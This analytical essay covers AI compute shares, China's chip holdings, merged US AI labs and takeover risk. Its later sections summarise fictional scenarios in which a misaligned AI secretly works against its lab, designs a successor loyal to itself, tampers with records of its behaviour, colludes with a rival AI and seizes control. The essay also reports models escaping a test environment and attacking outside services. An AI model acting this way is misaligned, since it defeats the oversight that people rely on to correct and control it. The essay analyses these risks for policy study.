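Priority orders and money can change who gets the chips, but they can't quickly increase the supply. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In *AI 2027*, it still supplies more than 80% of the chips for American AI in August 2027. Although an American priority order can make Nvidia serve the project first, it can't make TSMC's factories in Taiwan produce more.

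TSMC could make more AI chips if it made fewer chips for other products. Aschenbrenner estimated that AI took 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2024 and would take about 25% in 2026 and 100% by around 2028. In the short run, the tighter limits are on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, and on advanced packaging, which connects that memory to the processor. Dean expected each of these to limit growth in chip production to a factor of about 1.65 a year, with better chip designs providing the rest of the growth in compute.

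A government could pay for more chip factories. Aschenbrenner puts the cost of a large new TSMC plant at about $20 billion, so one year of the Apollo-scale budget would pay for twelve. This might be a better use of public money than outbidding Microsoft for existing chips. But a plant takes years to build, and the project's share of world compute would rise only if its share of the new chips were larger than its current share of compute.

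A war over Taiwan would have the opposite effect. Berg and Ho note that such a war could lead the government to start a national project, and that Nvidia might then be unable to supply the chips. Suppose the project has 38% of the world's compute when a blockade cuts the supply of new chips by 80%. The world stock would then grow from 100 units to 140 in a year, instead of 300. If the project got 70% of the new chips, its share would rise to 47%, and if it got 20%, its share would fall to 33%. Without the blockade, those shares would be 59% and 26%.

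The chips already in data centres would therefore matter much more in a war than in peacetime. A project that had already merged the labs would keep most of its share no matter who got the remaining supply, and rivals would struggle to catch up by buying chips. The government would also have a stronger reason to take over existing American data centres, since it could no longer wait for new ones.

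## China's share if its capacity were pooled

If China had pooled all the AI chips that its companies officially owned at the end of 2025, it would have had about 1 million H100e. That is 5% of the world stock and slightly less than Anthropic alone was using. Other estimates of China's share are as high as 15%, but they use different measures, and several include chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or rented abroad.

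### Where the 5% and the 15% come from

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and that their share has fallen over time. The estimate includes the Nvidia and AMD chips that mainland customers bought legally, plus every AI chip made by Huawei, China's leading chip designer. It excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

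The 15% figure comes from the same 2025 dataset of supercomputers that gave the United States 75%, and it counts compute by location. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) repeats it as China's share of all AI compute. Chips smuggled into China count toward its share if their cluster is in the dataset, but chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia. The sample also predates most of 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute tripled and China lost its legal supply of Nvidia chips, so 15% was probably too high by the end of the year even if it was right at the time.

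AI 2027's compute forecast estimates that Chinese companies were using 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024. It starts with the 9% that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu owned. It adds half of what companies outside the United States and China owned, because much of that was in Malaysia and Singapore, and Chinese companies were probably renting it or smuggling it home. Its estimates for later years are 12% to 13%.

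The choice of unit can also double China's estimated share. The *Europe 2031* compute forecast gives China about 11% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e. These figures imply that Chinese hardware would need roughly 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's, so measuring in gigawatts overstates how much computing China gets.

Official Chinese figures are nearer the low end. Tao reports that China had 788 exaFLOPS of 16-bit computing capacity by June 2025, and that the research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of the year. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, and an H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so IDC's figure is about 1.05 million H100e. A later official speech reportedly put the total at 1,590 exaFLOPS. If that is also a 16-bit figure, it is 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the world stock.

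### Smuggled chips

Smuggling could explain roughly the whole gap between the official count and the 8%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

The smuggling estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and news investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Nearly 90% of this comes from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Epoch AI allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, assumes that investigators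 detect about a quarter of all smuggling, and arrives at 530,000 H100e.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, which gives about 700,000 chips. Both methods depend on guesses about what reporters and prosecutors have missed. A detection rate of 10% would imply eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%.

Trade records offer some support. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, though some of these chips could already be counted in the 282,000.

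Adding 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips to the official holdings raises China's share from 5% to about 8%. The world total stays the same because Nvidia had already recorded the smuggled chips as sales. The Chinese government could probably pool them as easily as legal ones, since selling them inside China is not a crime. Keeping them running might be harder, because Nvidia would not service the clusters.

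### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to count everything Chinese companies can use. It arrives at 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the world stock:

| Source of compute | H100e |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

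The first three rows add up to 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 9% of the world stock, close to the 8% from Epoch AI's figures. ChinaTalk has a lower smuggling estimate because it assumes fewer of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, but it also counts about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese designers such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon.

The rented chips make up over a third of the total and are the hardest part to estimate. ChinaTalk estimates 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e by adding up known data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, and applying a multiplier for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets an upper bound of about 9 million, but that is all the compute for rent worldwide, so it hardly narrows the range.

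A companion article at ChinaTalk by Nick Corvino also arrives at 2.8 million, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do. He estimates that China needs about 558,000 H100e to train and run its models, and divides by 20%, his guess for the share of all Chinese chips at work at any moment. But the 558,000 already allows for idle time. On average, only about 271,000 H100e would be working at any moment, and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million. His range for the guess, 10% to 30%, gives results from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The match between the two articles is therefore weak evidence for 2.8 million.

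Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter export controls. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with them from China, but the chips in a training run mainly need to communicate with each other.

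A Chinese national project would not control these chips, which is a bigger problem. The Chinese government could order ByteDance to hand over its rental contracts, but an American cloud company could cancel them, either by choice or on the US government's orders. When Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, US law restricted the sale of chips to China but not remote access to them. The House had passed a bill to close that gap by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis, says that a US rule of 31 May extended licensing requirements to Chinese-owned buyers anywhere in the world. Under such a rule, Chinese subsidiaries would need a license to buy chips abroad but could still rent them from foreign owners.

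### Rated speed and real performance

Huawei's chips make up about 700,000 H100e, well over half of the official Chinese total. Their rated speed probably overstates the work they do, because CANN, Huawei's software for running them, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI's report on Huawei, the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. If Huawei's chips did only half the work their ratings imply, China's 5% share would fall to about 4%.

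But the H100e understates China's capacity to run finished models. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export controls. Together they count as only 224,000 H100e because they do arithmetic slowly, but they have high memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory), which is often the limit when a model writes its answers. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for this work. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's official share would be almost 11%. A pooled project might therefore be able to run more AI researchers than its 5% share suggests, while having too few good chips to train the next model.

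The best training chips in China are smuggled chips and the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell there until late 2023. Together they total about 570,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's count, or two-thirds of what OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025. The rest of the pool would include Huawei's chips, H20s, old A100s and designs from at least nine smaller Chinese companies. Moving work between these chips would be harder than in a merger of American labs, whose compute is mostly Nvidia's.

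### A pooled China and the American totals

The table compares four estimates of Chinese compute with the 6.13 million H100e that the five leading US labs used at the end of 2025, and with the roughly 14.2 million that the five US hyperscalers owned.

| What China pools | Million H100e | Share of 20 million | Five US labs, as a multiple | US hyperscalers, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official holdings | 1.0 | 5% | 6.1 | 14 |
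| Official and smuggled | 1.7 | 8% | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| ChinaTalk's total, with rented chips | 2.8 | 14% | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 15% of the world stock | 3.0 | 15% | 2.0 | 4.7 |

The comparison with the labs slightly overstates China's relative position, because the labs' figure counts only running chips. If a fifth of China's official chips were still waiting for installation, the merged labs would have almost eight times China's compute instead of six. The third row also counts some chips for both sides. ChinaTalk includes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance with Oracle, and any chips Oracle owns there are already in the hyperscalers' total.

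Whether China's true share is 5% or 15% matters most if the American labs stay separate. China would have needed 8.7% of the world stock to match OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e. A pooled Chinese project with only the official holdings would have been about the size of Meta's AI lab. With the smuggled chips it would have roughly equalled OpenAI, and with 15% of the world stock it would have been the largest AI project in the world, 1.7 times the size of OpenAI. It would have been far behind a merged American project in all three cases.

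### Total compute and frontier compute

Pooling would let the Chinese government move chips to frontier AI from other work, such as recommending videos or serving business customers. AI 2027 forecasts that China's total share of world compute will stay at about 13% through 2027, but that the part devoted to frontier AI will grow from 2% or 3% of world compute to 12%, because China will come to use 90% of its chips for that purpose.

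Dean is inconsistent about how much of China's compute went to frontier AI in late 2024. In one passage he says 20%, which gives 3% of world compute. In another he says 40% but gives 2%, though 40% of China's 14% share would be more than 5%. Pooling would roughly double China's frontier compute if the 40% is right, but would increase it four to six times if the 2% or 3% is right.

Either way, the Chinese project would have 12 million H100e at the end of 2027. Even with nearly all of China's compute, it would have only about 60% as much as Dean forecasts for OpenAI alone.

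In the *AI 2027* scenario, China's leader nationalises AI research in 2026 and merges the best companies into a collective led by the fictional company DeepCent. The government builds a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure housing for researchers. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and most new chips go to the zone.

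The merger gain for a real Chinese project is hard to estimate because Epoch AI reports Chinese companies' chips only as a group. If the largest company held a quarter of the country's compute, pooling everything would give the project four times that company's compute. Using 90% of the pooled compute for frontier AI would also take compute away from other uses. Corvino estimates that recommendation systems, surveillance, military systems and similar uses take about a third of the compute that runs AI models in China, and the state might be reluctant to switch off its own surveillance.

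### What China has done to pool compute

The Chinese state already owns or finances much of the country's computing. According to 2024 figures from the magazine Caijing, summarised by ChinaTalk, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu expected to invest over 130 billion yuan, state-owned telecom operators planned 84.5 billion, and local governments and state companies spent at least 27.5 billion in the first ten months. State spending makes up 46% of the total. These figures include networks and ordinary servers but omit ByteDance, so the state's share of AI chips is probably lower.

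China's "East Data, West Computing" programme began in 2022 with eight regional hubs meant to move data processing to inland provinces with cheap power. In 2025 the industry ministry set a goal of connecting public computing centres across the country under common standards by 2028, so that customers could buy capacity from any of them. Such a network would be more like a marketplace than a merger, because the owners would keep their chips and no single manager would decide what runs on them.

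Pooling could still raise the amount of useful work China's chips do. Local governments built many data centres that stood partly empty, and if Corvino's estimate of 20% utilisation is roughly right, most Chinese AI chips are idle, in transit or awaiting installation at any moment. A project that raised utilisation to 40% would do twice as much work without buying any chips, though old or poorly connected chips would mostly be useful for small experiments.

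Beijing has been more forceful about which chips companies buy. In 2025 it discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed sales to resume, and it told new data centres with state funding to use Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60%. These measures show that the government can direct private companies' purchases, but so far it has done so to support Huawei and other chipmakers rather than to concentrate chips in one lab. The policy may reduce the country's compute in the short run.

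None of these measures puts the chips of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei and DeepSeek under one command. The help Huawei's engineers gave DeepSeek was ordinary customer support. But the legal obstacles to a merger are lower in China than in the United States. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 already lets the state requisition civilian property after it orders a mobilisation. The American steel companies stopped their government in court, but a Chinese company would have little chance of doing the same.

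### Chips and memory through 2028

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, totaling 880,000 H100e. This would almost double China's official holdings. But Nvidia would ship about 23 million H100e that year, and the world stock would grow by about 33 million if sales followed their recent trend. Huawei's output would be under 3% of the new compute, so China's official share would fall to about 4% by the end of 2026 unless other sources made up the difference.

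Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million would use slower memory, which suits processing a model's input but not generating its answer.

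China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei could also smuggle in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers provided, for over $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. Under an optimistic forecast, China would produce enough memory for 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

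SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, is more optimistic about the processors. It estimates that SMIC, which makes most of them, will be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If all of this capacity went to Huawei's AI processors, SMIC could make tens of millions a year, but most would be useless for AI without enough memory. Huawei's chips would also be weak. SMIC can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030.

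American licences could add chips faster than Chinese factories can. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more memory. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies had to wait several months to order any, and could then do so only for certain institutions and uses. The H200 would be valuable for training. According to the Institute for Progress, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips of its generation in December 2025. A million H200s would double China's official holdings as of December 2025, but would be only 0.7% of a world stock of 137 million H100e at the end of 2027.

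### Low and high forecasts

Most of the low forecasts come from people who want to keep or tighten export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations, arguing to keep them, calculates that Huawei's output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei makes 4 million chips that year. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, gives the same percentages for 2026 and 2027, possibly from the same analysis. Writers who want tighter controls have a reason to describe Huawei as weak, which suggests that controls work, and smuggling as large, which suggests that they have gaps. ChinaTalk uses its uncertain count to argue that cloud companies should have to identify their customers. Epoch AI sells no chips, and its low forecast for Huawei is better evidence than Anthropic's because it shows how each supply of memory turns into chips.

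ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China already has enough compute for frontier AI and can make up for weak chips by using more of them. His argument suggests that export controls achieve little, and Nvidia would gain if they were loosened. He is right that many weak chips can do the work of a few strong ones. Huawei already connects 384 chips in one system and plans systems of 8,192, but this approach only helps if China can make enough chips.

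Dean's forecast of a 13% share for the end of 2027 is the highest of the detailed forecasts, and he wrote it to support a scenario in which China is a serious rival. *Europe 2031* assumes 15% by 2031, but it measures the share in gigawatts. The table shows what China would need to come near Dean's figure. Its totals are calculated from the estimates above and are not published forecasts.

| Source of compute at the end of 2027 | Low (million H100e) | High (million H100e) |
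|---|---|---|
| Chips already in China at the end of 2025 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 and 2027 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Other Chinese chips | 0 | 0.5 |
| Legal imports of the H200 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Newly smuggled chips | 0 | 2.9 |
| Chips rented abroad | 0 | 6.9 |
| Total | 2.7 | 17.6 |
| Share of 137 million | 2% | 13% |

The low case uses the bottom of Epoch AI's range for past smuggling and assumes that Huawei's output drops to 0.5 million H100e in 2027, once the foreign memory is gone. The low-case total is close to IDC's forecast for 2028, which converts to about 2.8 million H100e. In the high case, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which the Council on Foreign Relations considers very aggressive assumptions. The high case also assumes that smuggling doubles each year and that Chinese companies keep renting 5% of the world's compute.

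Without the rented chips, the high case falls to 10.7 million H100e, or 8% of the world stock. About two-thirds of the 13% would be foreign chips that China had rented, imported or smuggled since the end of 2025. A merged American project, by contrast, would mostly take over chips already in the United States. Washington could cut off much of China's compute by enforcing or extending its export rules, and a Chinese national project might give it a reason to.

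## The merged shares set against those assumed to be decisive

Nobody knows whether the five merged labs' 38% of the world's running AI compute would have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom, Aschenbrenner, and Hadshar and Davidson all discuss what a large lead in AI could do, but none of them derives the share of compute that would let its holder take control of the world. The merged project in *AI 2027* has 50%, but that figure is an estimate of how much American compute the government could easily integrate, not of how much it would need.

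Deriving the share of compute that would be decisive would require linking compute to the speed of research, and then linking a research lead to power over opponents who have armies and nuclear weapons. There is some evidence on the first link, but almost none on how large a research lead would have to be to overpower a rival state. The thresholds that writers use are therefore assumptions, and they measure different things.

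### Thresholds for a decisive lead

A project with more than half of the world's compute could do more AI work than everyone else combined, if all sides had equally good software. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), countries sign a treaty limiting AI development, and the AI system that enforces it has to run on most of the world's AI chips. Until enough new chips exist for this, intelligence agencies try to keep hidden compute below 5% of the world total, which suggests that a share much smaller than a majority could still be dangerous.

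Better software lowers the share a project needs. If its programs do the same work on half the chips, it can match everyone else combined with a third of the world's compute. In general, a project whose software is *a* times as efficient needs a share of 1/(1 + *a*). The merged labs, with 38%, would have needed software about 1.6 times as efficient as everyone else's, and OpenAI alone, with 11%, about 8 times.

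Another approach assumes the rest of the world won't act together, and so compares the project with its largest rival. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has twice the compute of the Chinese project DeepCent in August 2027, and the planned merger would raise that to five times.

A lead can also be measured in months. American officials in the same scenario fear that a six-month lead might leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattacks. The scenario's timeline suggests a slightly longer threshold. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that can replace its best programmers, and nine months later, in December, it has one that is better than the best people at every mental task. A rival nine months behind would just be automating programming when OpenBrain reached superintelligence. But Kokotajlo and Lifland think this progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so the necessary lead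 could be anything from about two months to almost four years.

### The results against each threshold

The table uses the estimates for the end of 2025. The third and fourth columns use a total of about 1.7 million H100e for China, counting both official and smuggled chips. The ranges in brackets run from China's official holdings alone to 15% of the world stock.

| Project | Share of world compute | Compute relative to the largest rival | More than five times the largest rival? | Months of growth gained over OpenAI |
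|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 11% | 1.1 times DeepMind | No | 0 |
| Five merged labs | 38% | 3.6 times China (2.0–6.1) | Only if China has just its official chips | 11 |
| Five merged labs, research compute only | 19% | 1.8 times China (1.0–3.1) | No | 11 |
| All five US hyperscalers | 71% | 8.4 times China (4.7–14) | Probably | 16 |
| Pooled China | 8% (5–15%) | 1.0 times OpenAI (0.6–1.7) | No | – |

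The labs' shares are based on running chips, while the shares for the hyperscalers and China are based on chips sold. The row for research compute compares the merged labs' research chips with all of China's chips, which assumes that China uses none of them to serve customers. This is the least favourable comparison for the American project, but a Chinese government that wanted to catch up might well use all its chips for research.

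Only the hyperscalers pass the threshold of half the world's AI compute. The five merged labs would fall short even if new chips took two quarters to go into operation, which would put their share in the mid-40s. They would need to take all of Google's and Meta's chips and stop serving the public to reach 51% to 55%.

The same merger easily passes the threshold in months, since 11 is more than both six and nine. People can therefore find a threshold to support either claim, that a merged project would be decisive or that it would not.

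The threshold of half seems the least useful of the three, because it compares the project with everyone else's chips, including those used to recommend Instagram videos. The comparison with the largest rival is better if the worry is a race with China, but its result depends heavily on how many chips China has smuggled in or rents abroad. The lead in months is the hardest to estimate but the closest to what matters, because a project needs time to turn better AI into weapons, money or influence before others catch up.

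### Converting compute into months

The months in the table come from a simple formula:

> months gained = 12 × ln(merger gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth of lab compute)

The gain from a merger can be measured by how long the largest lab would have needed to reach the merged project's size by growing at its usual rate. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, so a 3.5-fold gain equals about 11 months of growth. In AI 2027, where lab compute grows a little more slowly, the 2.5-fold gain equals about 9 months.

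Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would be worth about a year. The formula gives a similar figure, since their multiples of 4 to 5 come to 12 to 14 months at fourfold annual growth.

A smaller merger gains less time. A project without DeepMind would gain about 8 months over OpenAI, and one that merged only OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI would gain about 6. If DeepMind turned out to be the largest lab, at the top of its estimated range, merging all five would gain about 9 months. The hyperscalers' 16-month gain would also shrink to about 9 months if measured against Google, which already owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

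The merger would save more time if lab compute grew more slowly. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would need 16 months to increase its compute 3.5-fold on its own.

None of these figures measures a lead over China. If a pooled China doubled its compute every year, it would reach the merged labs' 6.1 million H100e in 22 months if it started with smuggled chips, or 31 months without them. By then the American project would have grown too. But China could trail by much less in the quality of its AI than in compute, particularly if it copied American methods or stole a finished model, as it does in AI 2027.

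### How much progress the months represent

Eleven months of compute growth produces less than eleven months of AI progress. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. A merger would provide the extra compute at once, but not the algorithms the lab would have discovered over those eleven months. On this estimate, the merger would initially be worth about 5.4 months of overall progress, slightly less than the six-month lead the scenario's officials fear.

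The extra compute would then help the project find better algorithms faster. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, and the project does about 22 months of algorithmic research in a year. If speed grows with compute to the power of 0.3, research is 1.5 times as fast and the project does about 17 months' worth. Since algorithms account for half of progress, this adds roughly 3 to 5 months to the lead, for a total of 8 to 11 months after a year. The simple formula may therefore be about right a year after the merger, though not on the day it happens.

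That assumes the merged project works as efficiently as a single lab and that its compute grows as fast as OpenAI's would have. A year of bureaucracy and incompatible software could use up most of the lead. The project could also gain more than the formula suggests by combining the labs' unpublished methods, which might be worth several months even without extra chips.

The effect of compute on research could change a great deal once AI systems do the research themselves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading labs from 2014 to 2024 to study whether research labour can replace compute for experiments. They found that it can in one version of their model, but not in another that assumes useful experiments grow with the leading models. Ten years of data from four companies aren't enough to show which version is right,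 and people did nearly all the research in that period.

If labour can replace experiments, a lab could greatly speed up its research by making its AI researchers more efficient, without getting more chips. The first lab to automate research could then pull away from its rivals even with a modest share of compute. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. In that case, a three-month lead could amount to nine months of progress at today's pace, and the formula would greatly understate the value of a small lead.

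If AI progress is limited by how many experiments can be run, adding AI researchers soon stops helping because they have to wait for results. A project with 3.5 times the compute could run 3.5 times as many experiments, so its share would matter more. But AI progress would be slower overall, and rivals would have more time to respond. A large share of compute might therefore give the clearest advantage when that advantage takes longest to become overwhelming.

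AI 2027 mostly assumes that experiments limit algorithmic progress. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast as a person, but its algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. In AI 2027's compute forecast, the leading lab uses just 6% of its compute in 2027 to run the AI researchers, because running more of them would leave too little compute for experiments, which get 35% by the end of the year.

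Even so, the scenario is inconsistent about how much faster research goes with more compute. In August 2027, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and works at half its pace, mainly because it is short of compute. Six months later, it has a fifth of the merged project's compute, but its AI speeds up research 150-fold, compared with 200-fold for OpenBrain's. A fivefold advantage in compute now comes with only a 1.3-fold advantage in speed. This is partly because OpenBrain has given up some capability to make its AI safer and has had the extra compute for only about three months.

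For now, AI doesn't clearly speed up AI progress. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that Anthropic's own tests show faster improvement since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. The report adds that full automation might only keep progress at its current rate, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If so, a lead of several months would stay at several months.

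### AI 2027 with and without a merger

AI 2027 has two endings, and only one includes a merger. The endings diverge in October 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers suspect that Agent-4, the company's most capable AI, is secretly working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the first ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. OpenBrain doesn't merge with anyone and has about 20% of the world's compute. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. OpenBrain uses older AIs to monitor Agent-5, but two of them are too weak to understand it and the third is Agent-4. Agent-5 wins officials' trust through useful advice and ordinary lobbying. By the middle of 2028 it controls almost all of OpenBrain's compute. A joint successor later replaces Agent-5 and its Chinese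 counterpart, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

An AI takeover in this scenario doesn't require a merger. A fifth of the world's compute is enough to start a takeover, because governments and companies give the AI most of the other things it needs, including factories, robots and weapons. But 20% wouldn't have been enough to win an open fight in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that Agent-5 might succeed in a coup that December but would be taking a risk, because people could still switch it off. By 2030, American and Chinese AIs have combined forces and no rival AI is left.

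In the other ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. Researchers cut off the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, question the copies separately and catch them in contradictions. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which is much easier to monitor. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, and DeepCent begins to catch up. The president merges the labs only after this happens.

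The merger in AI 2027 happens after the misaligned AI has lost control of OpenBrain's chips, and it plays no part in discovering that AI. The added compute helps offset a safety measure that has already made research 3.5 times slower, though a 2.5-fold increase probably wouldn't make up for the whole slowdown. DeepCent is still close behind when OpenBrain builds a superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than in the ending without a merger.

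In this second ending, a small group of people keeps control of AI. The superintelligence obeys senior OpenBrain executives and government officials, which gives them "power over the fate of humanity", according to the summary in AI 2027. The merged project's committee has between ten and twenty members, some of whom privately consider using the AI to take over. They can all read each other's conversations with it, which makes a secret plot harder. The merger may also help a little to prevent a takeover, because it brings several rival chief executives onto the committee.

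Both endings are fiction. They show how a takeover could happen with or without a merger, but not how likely either course is. They also differ in much more than the merger, so the better outcome in the second ending isn't evidence that merging helped.

### A scenario with several close rivals

AI Futures Project's later scenario starts differently, with two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only one month behind OpenBrain. The government therefore has another AI to compare with Agent-4 when OpenBrain's researchers report their suspicions about it. It orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the AI from Elaris, to examine each other for signs of misalignment.

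Over about a week, the two systems run hundreds of tests, including some that no human team could have designed without help. Elara-3 becomes confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has tampered with the records of its behaviour, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. Human experts find the results ambiguous and conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The president has it shut down.

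This scenario also ends in a merger. NeuroMorph joins Elaris voluntarily before the tests. After the tests, the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, but he first has to choose which lab should absorb the other. In AI 2027, officials plan to merge everything into OpenBrain if America's lead is threatened. If the president had done that in August, Agent-4 would have received the compute, and there might have been no Elara-3 to test Agent-4.

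An independent lab doesn't solve the whole problem. Before its shutdown, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, forms an alliance with the leading Chinese AI and later spreads its software, which more than a dozen countries start using. The AIs put their own chance of taking over at only 10% with the weapons and influence they have. If they waited to gather more, the United States would use its larger supply of compute to overtake them, so they bargain. Under the final deal, the two misaligned AIs get three-quarters of outer space and people keep Earth.

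The outcome is better than in the AI 2027 ending without a merger, partly because the rivals are close, but also because the scenario assumes that alignment is somewhat easier and the government is more competent. Its main author says he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, and that this is partly why Elaris succeeds. He says labs in a close race have less time for safety, but they also release powerful AIs earlier, which shows the public and the government what those AIs can do. In the story, an AI from NeuroMorph causes four deaths in a hospital, and Congress then gives the government the right to test the labs' models.

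More labs also mean more attempts at building a safe AI and more chances to build a dangerous one. If each of five labs independently has a 50% chance of producing a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one does is 97%, but the chance that all five do is only 3%. With a single project, both chances are 50%. The labs' results wouldn't be fully independent, because the labs use similar training methods and hire each other's staff, so the chance that all five fail is surely higher than 3%.

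Whether keeping the five labs separate is safer than merging them depends on what happens when aligned and misaligned AIs exist at the same time. Misaligned AIs can break laws and attack without permission, and attacking may be easier than defending. Aligned AIs have human supporters who can give them more compute, and this advantage is much larger if those supporters control most of the chips.

### Who could resist a misaligned system

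At the end of 2025, a misaligned system that took over OpenAI would have had 1.74 million H100e of compute. The other four labs would have had 4.4 million, 2.5 times as much, and their own advanced AIs to run on it. After a merger, the same system could have had all 6.1 million, with no American lab of comparable size left outside the project.

Independent labs could test a suspect AI with a model that didn't come from the same training, and use their compute to find and fix the security holes it was exploiting. Because their models would still be available, much less would be lost by switching the suspect AI off. In the scenario with close rivals, the United States can give up Agent-4 because it has Elara-3, while countries with no good alternative are more tempted to keep using Agent-4 despite the warnings. A merged project that had trained only one leading model would face the same temptation.

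AI systems have already taken over computers without permission. IFP describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. Hugging Face is not a frontier lab, yet it noticed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. This suggests that outsiders don't always need huge amounts of compute to detect a problem.

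AI 2027 gives another reason to doubt that detection requires rival labs. In the ending where OpenBrain catches Agent-4, it uses its own older models and several dozen outside researchers. A merged project could do the same. It could also keep two or three of the original labs' models in separate development and have them check each other. This would repeat some work but preserve some of the independence that a merger usually removes. However, the same people and software would control the chips that all the models ran on, so a system that got into that software could reach every model.

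The Chinese project in AI 2027 has a related weakness. Much of its compute is in one well-defended place, but American cyberattacks and its precautions against them still slow it by 25%, and later by 40%. A merged American project would be exposed in the same way.

### Using the lead to go slower

The best argument that a merger could reduce takeover risk is that it would give the project time to be careful. A lab with a rival one month behind can hardly stop for three months to investigate a strange result. A merged project would have no American rival, and it could use its extra compute to take many precautions.

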